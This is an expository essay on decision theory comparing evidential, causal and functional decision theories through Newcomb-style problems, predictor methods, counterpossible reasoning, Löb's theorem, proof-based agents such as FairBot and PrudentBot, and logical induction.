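Theories that judge an act by the agent's policy assume that the predictor's forecast depends on that policy. A causal theorist can agree, but will add that the predictor examined the policy as it was before the agent chose. To say what she controls when she chooses which boxes to take, both sides need to know which facts about her the forecast depends on, and whether her decision is one of them.

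### A separate node for the policy

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) sets out the options using causal graphs in which each ordinary variable has a second node, called its mechanism, that determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the rule that produces it. In Newcomb's problem the agent makes only one decision, so this rule is the same as her policy.

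Call her decision D, her policy D\*, the prediction P, its mechanism P\* and her winnings U. The arrows are:

D\* → D → U

D\* → P\* → P → U

Her policy replaces the "predisposition" in the simpler graph. If d is an action, d\* a policy and o what she has observed, the three main theories tell her to maximize different quantities:

EDT: E(U | D = d, Obs = o)

CDT: E(U | do(D = d), Obs = o)

FDT: E(U | do(D\* = d\*))

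An EDT agent infers D\* from D, and then the forecast from D\*. A CDT agent cuts the arrow from D\* to D. An FDT agent changes D\*, which changes both the decision and the forecast.

If the boxes are transparent, the graph needs another arrow from P to D, because the agent sees the result of the forecast before she decides. The EDT and CDT formulas include what she sees, and both theories recommend taking both boxes. The FDT formula leaves out what she sees, and an FDT agent takes only one box.

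### Twins with the same source code

In the version of the twin's dilemma that MacDermott and colleagues use, the agent can see that her opponent has the same source code as she does. She knows the code compiles into the same policy for both of them, but she can find out what that policy does only by deciding.

Here "intervening on her policy" could mean changing the result of compiling the code only in her own case, which would leave her twin's policy as it was. In that graph, the source code is a common cause of the two policies. The phrase could also mean changing how the code compiles everywhere, which would change her twin's policy too, so the graph has an arrow from her policy to her twin's. MacDermott and colleagues call this second kind of graph logical-causal because the intervention is on an abstract variable instead of a physical one.

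They classify a theory by whether it conditions, intervenes in a physical graph or intervenes in a logical one. They also ask whether it is "updateful", meaning that the agent selects an action and conditions on what she has observed, or "updateless", meaning that she selects a policy and doesn't. This gives six theories:

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
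| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT recommends taking one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem without any logical nodes, because the physical and logical graphs of those problems are the same. But it recommends defecting against the twin, so an agent who intervenes on her policy needs a logical node to cooperate. An agent who conditions on her policy can cooperate without one, because her policy is evidence about her twin's. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

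Whether Newcomb's problem needs a logical node depends on how the predictor works. If he examined the agent's compiled policy, a different policy would have caused a different prediction. But if he obtained her source code and compiled his own copy, changing the result of compiling hers would not affect his copy, just as it would not affect her twin. Updateless CDT would then recommend taking both boxes.

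The graph also doesn't show that an agent standing at the boxes can set D\*. A two-boxer will say that the agent can by then set only D.

The theories also need different information about the world. To apply EDT, an agent could watch similar people face the problem and record what they choose and win. To apply CDT, she could run an experiment that assigns acts to these people at random, provided the predictor can't foresee the assignment. For updateless CDT, the experiment would assign policies instead. There is no such experiment for the logical interventions that FDT uses, and MacDermott and colleagues count this against the theory.

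In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why an FDT agent has to suppose something mathematically false about her function when she could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which could easily have been true. Setting D\* in the physical graph comes close to this supposition, and it is enough when a predictor examines her policy, but not when she faces a twin.

A correspondent whose letter appears in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) suggests that FDT may not be a new decision rule. On this view, people have been formalizing problems with good predictors incorrectly, and once they draw the right graph, Pearl's standard methods give the right answer. But the two sides disagree about which graph is right, so a two-boxer could accept the suggestion and keep her own graph.

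### Forecasting a policy instead of an act

If the prediction depends on the act itself, some problems are inconsistent. Suppose the predictor fills the transparent box if and only if he forecasts that the agent will take one box, and her policy is to take both boxes if it is full and one if it is empty. His forecast is then wrong whether or not he fills the box, although he is supposed to be nearly always right.

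The act and the prediction would each need an arrow to the other, but causal graphs don't allow loops. Meacham avoids the contradiction by ruling out such policies. MacDermott and colleagues instead propose that an accurate prediction should always depend on the agent's policy. For example, the predictor can forecast what the agent would do if she saw a full box, and he can be right whatever her policy is.

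A commenter on the August 2025 post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* points out that the same difficulty arises in Bomb. The agent may find no note, a note saying that the predictor forecast Left, or a note saying that he forecast Right. With two boxes to choose from, she has 2³ = 8 possible policies. One is to take Left if there is no note and otherwise take the box the note doesn't name. Under that policy, any truthful note would make the forecast wrong, so a predictor who errs only once in 10²⁴ cases could hardly ever leave her a truthful note.

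The commenter assumes that the chance of a note doesn't depend on her policy, and finds that she should take Left if there is no note and Right if a note says that Left contains a bomb. MacAskill recommends the same. FDT's advice changes if the predictor forecast what she would do on reading that note.

### Four ways to predict a choice

MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that most ways of predicting an agent's choice have nothing to do with her algorithm. The predictor might go by her nationality, if Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. He might know how she has acted in the past, or he might have painted the open box green because he knows green is her favourite colour and she will struggle to leave it behind. MacAskill thinks FDT would recommend taking both boxes in all these cases, although the intuition in favour of one-boxing never seemed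 to depend on how the predictor makes the prediction.

The advice can differ from one method to another, as the following table shows for the usual closed box.

| Method | Sense of "type" the forecast depends on | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | Her algorithm, and through it her behavioural type | One box | Both, unless she may be the simulation | One box |
| Partial model of her reasoning | Part of her algorithm | One box | Both | One box, if a different output would change the forecast often enough |
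| Past behaviour | Her earlier brain states and policy | One box, unless she knows her record and how he uses it | Both | Depends on what produced her record |
| Nationality | None of the four, only a fact that correlates with them | One box, unless she knows the method | Both | Both, if she knows the method |

Suppose half the participants are Scots and half are English, 90% of the Scots take one box, and 90% of the English take both. A predictor who looks only at nationality is right 90% of the time. For someone who doesn't know his method, EDT gives the usual expected payoffs for that accuracy, $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two. But a Scot who knows the method can be certain that the closed box is full. Taking it alone would get her $1,000,000 and taking both $1,001,000, so all three theories recommend both. An English participant who knows the method can be certain that the box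 is empty, and should also take both.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) excludes such participants from Newcomb's problem. He requires that nothing the agent knows about herself or the prediction method should change how likely she thinks the prediction is to be right, given her choice. Ahmed called the problem science fiction, but Neal argues that a predictor could meet this condition with present-day technology by using statistical patterns. The predictor would not be near-perfect, but he would be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices. Neal thinks anyone who pictures such a predictor concretely will see that the agent should take both boxes.

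That may be how most people react to a statistician with a questionnaire. FDT's defenders can often agree, as Levinstein and Soares do about the predictor who looks only at eye colour. But an FDT agent who doesn't know the predictor's method has to consider whether the prediction might depend on her function. If c is her probability that a 90% accurate forecast does, one-boxing is worth more to her whenever 0.8 × c × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which only requires c to be above 0.125%.

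Past behaviour is a harder case for FDT. Suppose the predictor knows that the agent took one box in the same problem last week. If the decision function she uses today also produced that act, then supposing it has a different output today means supposing that she acted differently last week and left him a different record to consult. If he relies instead on how often she buys lottery tickets, his prediction is much less closely connected to her present reasoning. MacAskill treats all forecasts from past behaviour as mere correlations, which seems hasty.

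Demski accepts that FDT may two-box more often than people would like. He suggests distinguishing evidential Newcomb problems, in which the agent's act is evidence about the forecast, from functional ones, in which the forecast depends on her function. If the forecaster's method is as weak as asking her nationality, he isn't sure she should one-box.

He also thinks nationality might be more than a correlation. Perhaps 10% of Scots grew up with a certain fairy tale, and the tale is part of why a particular Scot two-boxes. If her reasoning had led her to take one box, the others who grew up with the tale might have reasoned the same way. Demski says a shift of 10% could be too small to change what a predictor expects of Scots. But if 55% of them two-boxed, the same shift would make one-boxing more common.

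### When the forecast comes later

For CDT, it doesn't matter whether the predictor makes his forecast before or after the act. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post of July 2026, describes a predictor who runs his algorithm only after the agent has chosen and then fills the box. If he works from an old brain scan without looking at what she did, her act still doesn't cause his forecast, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. The post concludes that a CDT agent can't believe in reliable predictors of herself. This is an exaggeration, since she can be 99% confident that he has predicted what she will actually do, although she can't keep that confidence when she supposes that she does something else.

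A predictor could also detect the decision itself. Neal mentions a proposal by Slezak (2013) to use brain signals that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. If the signal comes from a decision in Spohn's sense, then the decision causes the forecast and CDT should recommend taking one box. Neal dismisses the proposal because Newcomb's problem is supposed to leave the agent plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, and she could hardly reconsider in half a second.

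### The agent who may be a simulation

Neal thinks that near-perfect forecasts are possible only if the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts, and that CDT then recommends taking one box. His argument depends on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. If functionalism is true, the simulation is conscious and its experience is just like the real person's. Someone deciding how many boxes to take therefore can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. This gives her a causal reason to take one box, because her choice may cause the predictor to fill it.

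Let s be her probability of being the simulation, and suppose she cares only about what the real person wins. Compared with taking both boxes, taking one has a causal advantage of:

s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* calculates that one-boxing has an advantage of $499,500 if s is one half. One-boxing is better whenever s is above about 0.1%.

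The argument can also work for less accurate predictors. In an example from the same paper, the predictor is right 75% of the time because he tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he fills the box at random. If it lands tails, he simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes only one box. Philosophers disagree about how likely the agent should think it is that she is the simulation. "Halfers" think the chance of tails is still one half, so she has a one-in-four chance of being the simulation. "Thirders" count the copies of her that might exist, two after tails and one after heads, and put the chance at one in three. The advantage of one-boxing is $249,250 for halfers and about $332,667 for thirders, so CDT recommends taking one box on either view.

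Neal finds that if the predictor runs several unreliable simulations, choosing at random may be best. An agent who takes one box most of the time can expect most of the simulations to do the same. That may be enough for the predictor to fill the box, and she still has some chance of taking the extra $1,000 herself.

This works only if the simulation is extremely detailed. A commenter on *Why one-box?* points out that the simulated agent must be able to look out of the window and see a bird in a tree, because if anything gave the simulation away, she might take one box there and both in reality. *Pragmatic FDT* accepts that an agent clever enough to spot the simulation should do that.

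The simulation argument and FDT differ over what the agent influences, though they might look the same. In the simulation argument, she influences either the contents of the box or what the real person takes from the table, depending on whether she is the simulation or the real person. An FDT agent supposes that the output of her decision function determines both.

*Critiques of FDT* combines the two ideas in an example where someone wakes up in one of two identical white rooms, depending on a coin toss. A box in the room contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails, so taking the box is worth $4,950 on average. The post argues that it is pointless to ask whether she should take it "if the coin landed tails", because she can't tell how it landed. It makes the same argument about Bomb, where the agent may be the simulation and so doesn't know that taking Left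 will burn her.

The post adds that she is both people at different times, and that under FDT there is therefore no difference between one-boxing and being a one-boxer. *Notes on Can you control the past*, a reply to Carlsmith's essay, takes a similar view of copies. It argues that if the same algorithm runs in many places, there is no further fact about which copy is really "you". This view would remove the gap between influencing the box and influencing the act, but a causal theorist has little reason to accept it, since the copies occupy different places and have different effects.

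The post's point about Bomb applies only to versions in which the predictor simulates the agent. A commenter suggests a version in which the predictor analyses the agent's brain instead, and another reader adds that FDT doesn't require the agent to wonder whether she is a simulation. So even if the post is right about Bomb as MacAskill wrote it, it doesn't answer his objection to FDT in general.

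*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy?* considers extending the argument by having the agent identify with any accurate forecast of her, simulated or not, because it matches her behaviour. This is much less natural, since a forecast on a sheet of paper wouldn't be deliberating about the boxes as a conscious simulation would. Without this extension, CDT has no reason to recommend one box to someone whose predictor relied on her DNA at birth. The paper notes that CDT wouldn't even advise her to commit to one-boxing at any later point in her life.

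### Whether two devices run the same algorithm

FDT needs a criterion for when a predictor's simulation runs the same algorithm as the agent. MacAskill thinks no fact settles this. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning there, the foreign calculator works out a sum and then gives the negative of the answer. But if people in that country use the sign for positive numbers, both calculators run the same algorithm. Nothing physical about the calculator favours either description.

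Whether the predictor ran the agent's algorithm may depend on how someone chooses to interpret his machine, and if it does, so does FDT's advice. Most accounts of computation match physical states to computational ones, and MacAskill points out that many such matchings are possible. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. To suppose that her algorithm gave a different output, she would then have to suppose that the economy was different too, though it has nothing to do with the boxes.

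*Pragmatic FDT* replies that the agent doesn't need to know whether two algorithms are really the same. She needs only a reliable way to translate between them. If f is her decision function and g describes some other process, she looks for a relabelling φ of inputs and outputs such that:

g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

For the two calculators, φ leaves the inputs unchanged and adds or removes the minus sign on the outputs. The agent starts with CDT's recommendation, then looks for processes that probably match her own in this way. For each one, she works out what she would gain by choosing as if she also set that process's output, weighted by the probability that the match is real. If no match would gain her anything, she follows CDT. Nobody has found a match between a person's brain and the US economy that the person could gain from, so she can ignore the economy.

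This account deals well with machines whose output is the reverse of the agent's. A machine that printed "two" whenever the agent took one box would be just as useful to a predictor who knew how to read it, and the contents of the box would depend on the agent's output in the same way.

It is less clear how an agent can know that a match is real. The post recommends ordinary tests, such as trying many inputs to see whether the two processes ever give different outputs. This works for calculators, because testers can enter as many sums as they like. But an agent facing the boxes has only one input, and her function gives one output for it. She wants to know what the simulation would have done if that output had been different. The post says that it ignores such questions, yet it rejects a match between decisions and genes because nobody has seen a gene change with a decision. Rejecting that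 match still requires some idea of what would vary with what.

Demski calls indeterminacy "obviously a big challenge" for FDT, but he argues that it is a problem for the other theories too. If physics is ultimately mathematical, then asking what would have happened if an agent had acted differently means asking what would follow if a mathematical fact were different, so the problem arises for CDT as well. It arises for EDT when agents can prove what they will do. Demski also doubts that causal facts are always easier to discover. A robot that plays repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself may find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than to work out that the two run on separate computers.

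Demski adds that people need facts about which computations are running for other reasons, such as to say whether an organism is suffering. Many people who use probabilities also accept that probabilities are partly subjective, so the links between algorithms might be subjective too. He grants that more indeterminacy is still worse than less, and that an account of computation would be unsatisfactory if it implied that the economy might be running someone's algorithm. His argument shows that FDT's rivals also have unfinished work, but not that they have as much, since a two-boxer can work out CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem without determining what the predictor's machine computes.

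### Small changes that reverse the advice

MacAskill also objects that tiny physical differences would change what an FDT agent should do. Suppose some bodily condition, like the lesion in the smoking case, makes people one-box and also causes money to appear in the closed box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose the money appears because someone checks for the condition and fills the box for those who have it. MacAskill presumes that FDT would then recommend taking one box, and asks why another person's involvement in the causal chain should matter. He imagines gradually simplifying that person, or gradually making the condition itself more like a predictor, so that FDT's recommendation has to change at some point.

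FDT's defenders can hold that the link between a decision and a prediction of it depends on whether the predictor models the agent's reasoning, not on how sophisticated the predictor is. *Pragmatic FDT* describes a predictor who looks for a gene that has a 99.9% correlation with two-boxing. Although he is a person making a forecast, his forecast depends on the gene and not on the agent's reasoning, so the post recommends taking both boxes. An EDT agent who doesn't know whether she has the gene would take only one.

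Demski responds to the gradual series of cases by arguing that, under every theory of expected utility, a tiny change can sometimes reverse the advice. If one act is worth 0.999 and another 1, slightly adjusting either value can change which act is better. CDT's advice can also change if someone slightly alters the bias of a coin that determines which of two causal structures the agent is in.

At those points, though, the two acts are worth almost the same, so her choice matters little. MacAskill's series is more troubling if dependence is all or nothing. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing under FDT if the forecast depends on her function, and $1,000 less if it doesn't, so a single step in the series could change the difference by $980,000. The objection is much weaker if the dependence increases gradually, because FDT's advice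 would then change when the two acts were worth about the same. An agent who was unsure whether the forecast depended on her function would also change her mind gradually. But FDT has no agreed measure of how much one process depends on another.

*Pragmatic FDT* embraces the changes in advice and says there are more of them than MacAskill realized. It advises the agent to take both boxes if the predictor knows only her nationality, and usually if he is a shrewd person with good intuition about how people will choose. If he can simulate her, she should take one box unless she can tell that she isn't in the simulation. The advice about the shrewd person fits poorly with the post's method, in which she weighs a possible match between his forecast and her reasoning by its probability. If she would otherwise expect an empty box, even a 1% chance of such a match makes one-boxing worth about $10,000,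 compared with $1,000 for taking both.

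## Weighing an action that one's own algorithm rules out

An agent who knows what a forecast depends on still has to compare her options. If her reasoning is deterministic, it can give only one output in any situation. Suppose that output is "one-box". The statement "my function outputs 'two-box'" is then false in the same way as "6288 + 1048 = 3159". To weigh taking both boxes, an FDT agent has to work out what would follow if the statement about her function were true.

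### Conditionals with impossible "if" clauses

A counterpossible is a conditional whose "if" clause is logically impossible. On the account of such conditionals that David Lewis set out in *Counterfactuals* (1973), which became standard, "if A were true, C would be true" holds if C is true in the possible worlds most like ours among those where A is true. If A is true in no possible world, nothing can make the conditional false, so it counts as true whatever C is.

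This doesn't help an FDT agent who will take one box. "If my function output 'two-box', the closed box would be empty" comes out true, but so does "if my function output 'two-box', the closed box would be full". She can't use these conditionals to compare her options because they support every conclusion about the option she won't take.

Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, defend the standard account's verdict, but others find it hard to believe. Thomas Hobbes thought he had squared the circle, which is impossible. In *Impossible Worlds* (1997), Daniel Nolan points out that if Hobbes had secretly succeeded, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. That seems true, and the claim that they would have cared a great deal seems false. Nolan therefore adds impossible worlds to the possible ones, so that a counterpossible can be false. This approach still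 needs an account of which impossible worlds are most like ours, and logicians continue to propose new systems, as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

A causal theorist can avoid impossible worlds even if determinism is true. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* has an agent consider possible worlds where she acts differently but every fact that her decision doesn't causally affect is the same as in the actual world. An FDT agent can't do the same, because a given function has the same output on the same input in every possible world.

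MacAskill thinks that an agent using functional decision theory (FDT) would have to imagine unrecognisable worlds to weigh an action her algorithm rules out. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he tries to picture the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Either mathematics as a whole is very different there, or every statement is true, because anything follows from a contradiction. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so he ends up imagining a world without atoms, electrons or anything of value. If an agent pictured her alternatives like this, she would prefer whatever she was going to do anyway, as long as it was worth more than nothing. MacAskill concludes that FDT is less a theory than "a promissory note" until its defenders explain these conditionals.

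Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians readily discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent needs only enough of this ability to judge how a predictor's forecast would change if her function had a different output. People already do something similar when they notice that others are predicting them.

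They also treat the scenarios an agent imagines as tools for calculation, like notes on scratch paper, which can leave out almost everything. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of the missing electrons, because an agent who writes "output: two-box; forecast: two-box; closed box: empty" hasn't described a whole world and so doesn't need to specify its physics.

The comparison with mathematicians is weaker. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so a mathematician who asks what would follow if it were false is exploring something that may be true. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent Fiona, however, is nearly certain that her function outputs "one-box". Their example of Fermat's last theorem fits her case better, because mathematicians have proved it. If it were false, they say, elliptic curves would have different properties. Mathematicians can draw that conclusion from an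 assumption they know is false, but they can also derive a contradiction from the same assumption, so Fiona needs a rule for which consequences to keep.

### Agents that search for proofs

One way to make the problem precise is to write the agent and its surroundings as two computer programs. A proof-based agent searches for proofs of statements such as "if I output a, the payoff is u" and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove.

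Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs the agent's own program and fills the closed box only if the program outputs "one-box". Anyone who can read both programs can then prove two things:

If the agent outputs "one-box", the payoff is $1,000,000.

If the agent outputs "two-box", the payoff is $1,000.

So the agent takes one box. FDT's official formula needs someone to supply a graph of what depends on what, but here the agent works out the dependence from the programs.

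The conditionals in these proofs are *material* conditionals, which are false only when the "if" clause is true and the rest is false. A material conditional with a false "if" clause is therefore always true, so an agent that could prove it won't take an action could also prove any payoff for that action. As *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* explains, an agent that is sure what it will do may do it because it is sure.

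Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how this happens in the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about how much money it gets. The agent's program works like this:

1. Spend a long time looking for a proof of some statement of the form "if the agent takes $5 the payoff is x, and if it takes $10 the payoff is y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
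2. If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take the $5.
3. Otherwise, take the $10.

The program for the rest of the world pays out whatever the agent takes. If the agent searches long enough for a proof, it always takes the $5, although one would expect it to find no proof that $5 is better and to take the $10.

The explanation is a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Take any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. Löb's theorem says that if the system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can prove P itself. In symbols, with □P meaning "P is provable":

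□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P" only if it can already prove P. For example, if it could prove "if there is a proof that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2", it could also prove 1 = 2. This is surprising because it seems that a trustworthy system should be able to prove that whatever it proves is true.

In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 the payoff is $5, and if it takes $10 the payoff is $0".

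1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. The agent finds it, sees that $5 is more than $0, and takes the $5.
3. The payoff is $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P has a false "if" clause and is also true.
5. So if there is a proof of P, P is true. The formal system can check this reasoning, because it relies only on the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
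7. The agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The system can also prove that the payoff is $10 if the agent takes the $10. The two conditionals don't contradict each other, because the agent never takes the $10 and so both are true. Thinking for longer wouldn't help the agent notice its mistake, since a long search guarantees that it finds the spurious proof.

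They admit they made the error easier by having the agent take the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. A fairer agent would accept the first proof it found about the two payoffs and take the bill with the higher payoff according to that proof. If it looked for short proofs first, it would take the $10, because the true payoffs are so easy to prove. But spurious proofs can be short too. If someone rewrote the world's program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, proofs of the true payoffs would get longer, while the spurious proof would stay about the same length, so the agent could find it first.

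People don't have this trouble. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may struggle to imagine taking the $5, and may decide that she would have to be blind to do it. Her absurd prediction does no harm because it is about the worse option. The program makes an equally absurd prediction about the *better* option, so it never takes that option and never gets evidence that the prediction is wrong.

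### Doing what one has proved one won't do

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent that performs an action whenever it sees a proof that it will. A proof that the agent will take the $5 makes it take the $5, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof, and the same argument works for any other action. This makes the agent easy to exploit, since someone who wanted to control it would only have to show it the right proof.

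The usual fix is to make the agent defy such proofs. Before it considers payoffs, it looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. Writers on the subject call this the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers steer towards each other and each waits for the other to swerve.

Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem follows this rule. It can easily prove that taking the $10 pays $10. If it could also prove that taking the $10 pays $0, it could combine the two proofs into a proof that it won't take the $10, since the payoff can't be both. But then it would already have found that proof and taken the $10, which would make the proof's conclusion false. A reliable system doesn't prove false statements, so there is no spurious proof to find, and the agent takes the $10. (Its search for proofs about its own act has to go somewhat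 further than its search for payoffs.)

The agent now avoids spurious proofs by never knowing what it will do until it does it. This isn't enough in a case known as Troll Bridge, where an agent can cross a bridge and gain $10 or stay where it is and gain nothing. A troll blows up the bridge if the chicken rule is the only reason the agent crosses, which would mean that the agent's logic had gone wrong. Suppose there were a proof that crossing leads to an explosion. The agent would then cross only if the chicken rule made it, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Such a proof would therefore make its own conclusion true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it stays where it is, even though its logic is fine and the bridge is safe.

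Newcomb's problem raises a different difficulty if the agent can calculate much more than the predictor. Suppose the predictor reasons about the agent for a short time and then fills the closed box or leaves it empty. The agent can run the predictor's entire program and prove whether the box is full. If it is empty, the agent can prove that taking only the closed box pays $0 and taking both pays $1,000. If it is full, the agent can prove that taking both pays $1,000 more than taking only the closed box. Either way the agent takes both, and a predictor who foresees this leaves the closed box empty. These proofs aren't spurious, and the chicken rule doesn't block them. The agent loses the million because it treats the forecast as a fact it has already worked out, much as a CDT agent does.

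### Programs that cooperate by proof

Proofs about one's own behaviour can also be useful. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) consider a prisoner's dilemma between two programs that can read each other's source code. Earlier writers had found that such programs can cooperate if each is a copy of a program that cooperates when the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot.

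No program can exploit CliqueBot, but it cooperates with very few of them. Critch (2016) notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that such a program would defect against a copy of itself with a harmless comment added. Running the other program to see what it does isn't a good alternative, because if both programs try this, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

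Barasz and colleagues propose FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It is hard to guess what two FairBots would do. If both cooperate, each seems to be right to, and the same is true if both defect. Vladimir Slepnev showed that they cooperate. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first":

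1. If there is a proof of A, the second FairBot finds it and cooperates, so B is true.
2. If there is a proof of B, the first FairBot finds it and cooperates, so A is true.
3. So if there is a proof of "A and B", then A and B are both true.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of "A and B".

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and even use different formal systems, provided that both systems can prove what a suitable simpler system proves. If their logic is reliable, neither ever cooperates with a program that defects against it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same argument to show that a pair of FairBots is in equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

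FairBot's drawback is that it also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone and which FairBot could safely exploit. Barasz and colleagues don't consider this a virtue. They imagine someone with a cold who would rather stay at home than infect her friends. The virus could have mutated and made her much sicker. Because it hasn't, it is technically cooperating with her, but she wouldn't feel obliged to go out and spread it in return.

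The improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against DefectBot, which always defects. The table shows what each program on the left does against each program at the top.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
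| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

PrudentBot needs a slightly stronger formal system for its second proof than for its first. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But ordinary arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists, since an inconsistent system would prove everything, and arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds the assumption that arithmetic is consistent. It also has to check how its opponent treats a third party, because Barasz and colleagues prove that any program of this general kind that checks only how its opponent treats it, and cooperates with FairBot, must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

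These programs respond to different senses of "type". CliqueBot responds to the text of the other program, which is even more specific than its algorithm. FairBot and PrudentBot treat any two opponents alike if those opponents provably behave the same way towards every program. They respond to what the other program would do, whatever algorithm produces that behavior, as Newcomb's predictor does.

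Barasz and colleagues acknowledge limits to their results. No program can do best against every opponent, since someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except a chosen program. The programs exchange source code with perfect reliability, which rarely happens in real life, and finding the proofs might take impossibly long. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources. Barasz and colleagues also say people's ability to read one another only slightly resembles what these programs do.

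They think provability gives agents "a genuine framework for counterfactual reasoning". This is less clear, because FairBot never considers what would happen if it defected. It follows a fixed rule, and someone else has worked out that the rule is a good one. A causal theorist could also submit FairBot, since the other program will read and respond to it. So the result shows that logic can coordinate two programs without a common cause or identical code, but an agent facing Newcomb's boxes still has to evaluate the action it won't take.

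Löb's theorem also causes trouble outside programs that search for proofs. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about their own reasoning. Most of these logics say that whatever an agent knows is true. If she can know this about herself, Löb's theorem implies that she knows everything, including falsehoods. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

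### Probabilities for logical facts

An agent might avoid certainty about its own act by assigning it a probability below 1. But in ordinary probability theory, every logical truth has a probability of 1. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, an ideal agent that knows its own source code must therefore know what it will do. Real agents can't work out every consequence of what they know, so they have logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about facts that logic alone settles. Someone who hasn't calculated the thousandth digit of π can reasonably give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

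In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction, the best-known theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. It works like a betting market in these statements, with prices as probabilities. The market keeps adjusting its prices so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. An agent using these probabilities could compare its expected winnings given that its program outputs "one-box" with its expected winnings given that it outputs "two-box". Yudkowsky and Soares mention a similar idea, an evidential version of FDT in which the agent conditions on its function's output, but they don't know how to define the probabilities when the condition is false.

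Logical induction gives the agent such probabilities at first. But as the agent learns how its program works, the probability of the action it won't take falls towards zero, and the estimates that depend on it become unreliable. The agent never tests these estimates because it never takes the action. This is EDT's old difficulty with acts of probability zero. Demski and Garrabrant add that a little uncertainty doesn't prevent spurious proofs. An agent that is 95% sure it is facing the five-and-ten problem can make the usual mistake within that 95%.

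The agent could test its estimates by sometimes acting at random. If it occasionally took the $10, it would learn that taking the $10 pays $10. But this can fail when someone predicts the agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe a candidate for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read her source code. If she steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may not care about a single anomaly. She would then learn from her experiments that stealing pays, even though she wouldn't get the job if she normally stole.

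If the predictor in Newcomb's problem always foresees what an agent normally does but can't foresee its experiments, the agent would learn from them to take both boxes.

| What the agent normally does | Usual payoff | Payoff when it tries the other action |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | $0 |

The agent finds that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, whether it usually takes one box or both. A causal theorist would say that this is correct. A one-boxer would say that the agent wanted to know what happens when an action is in character, but has learned what happens when it acts out of character.

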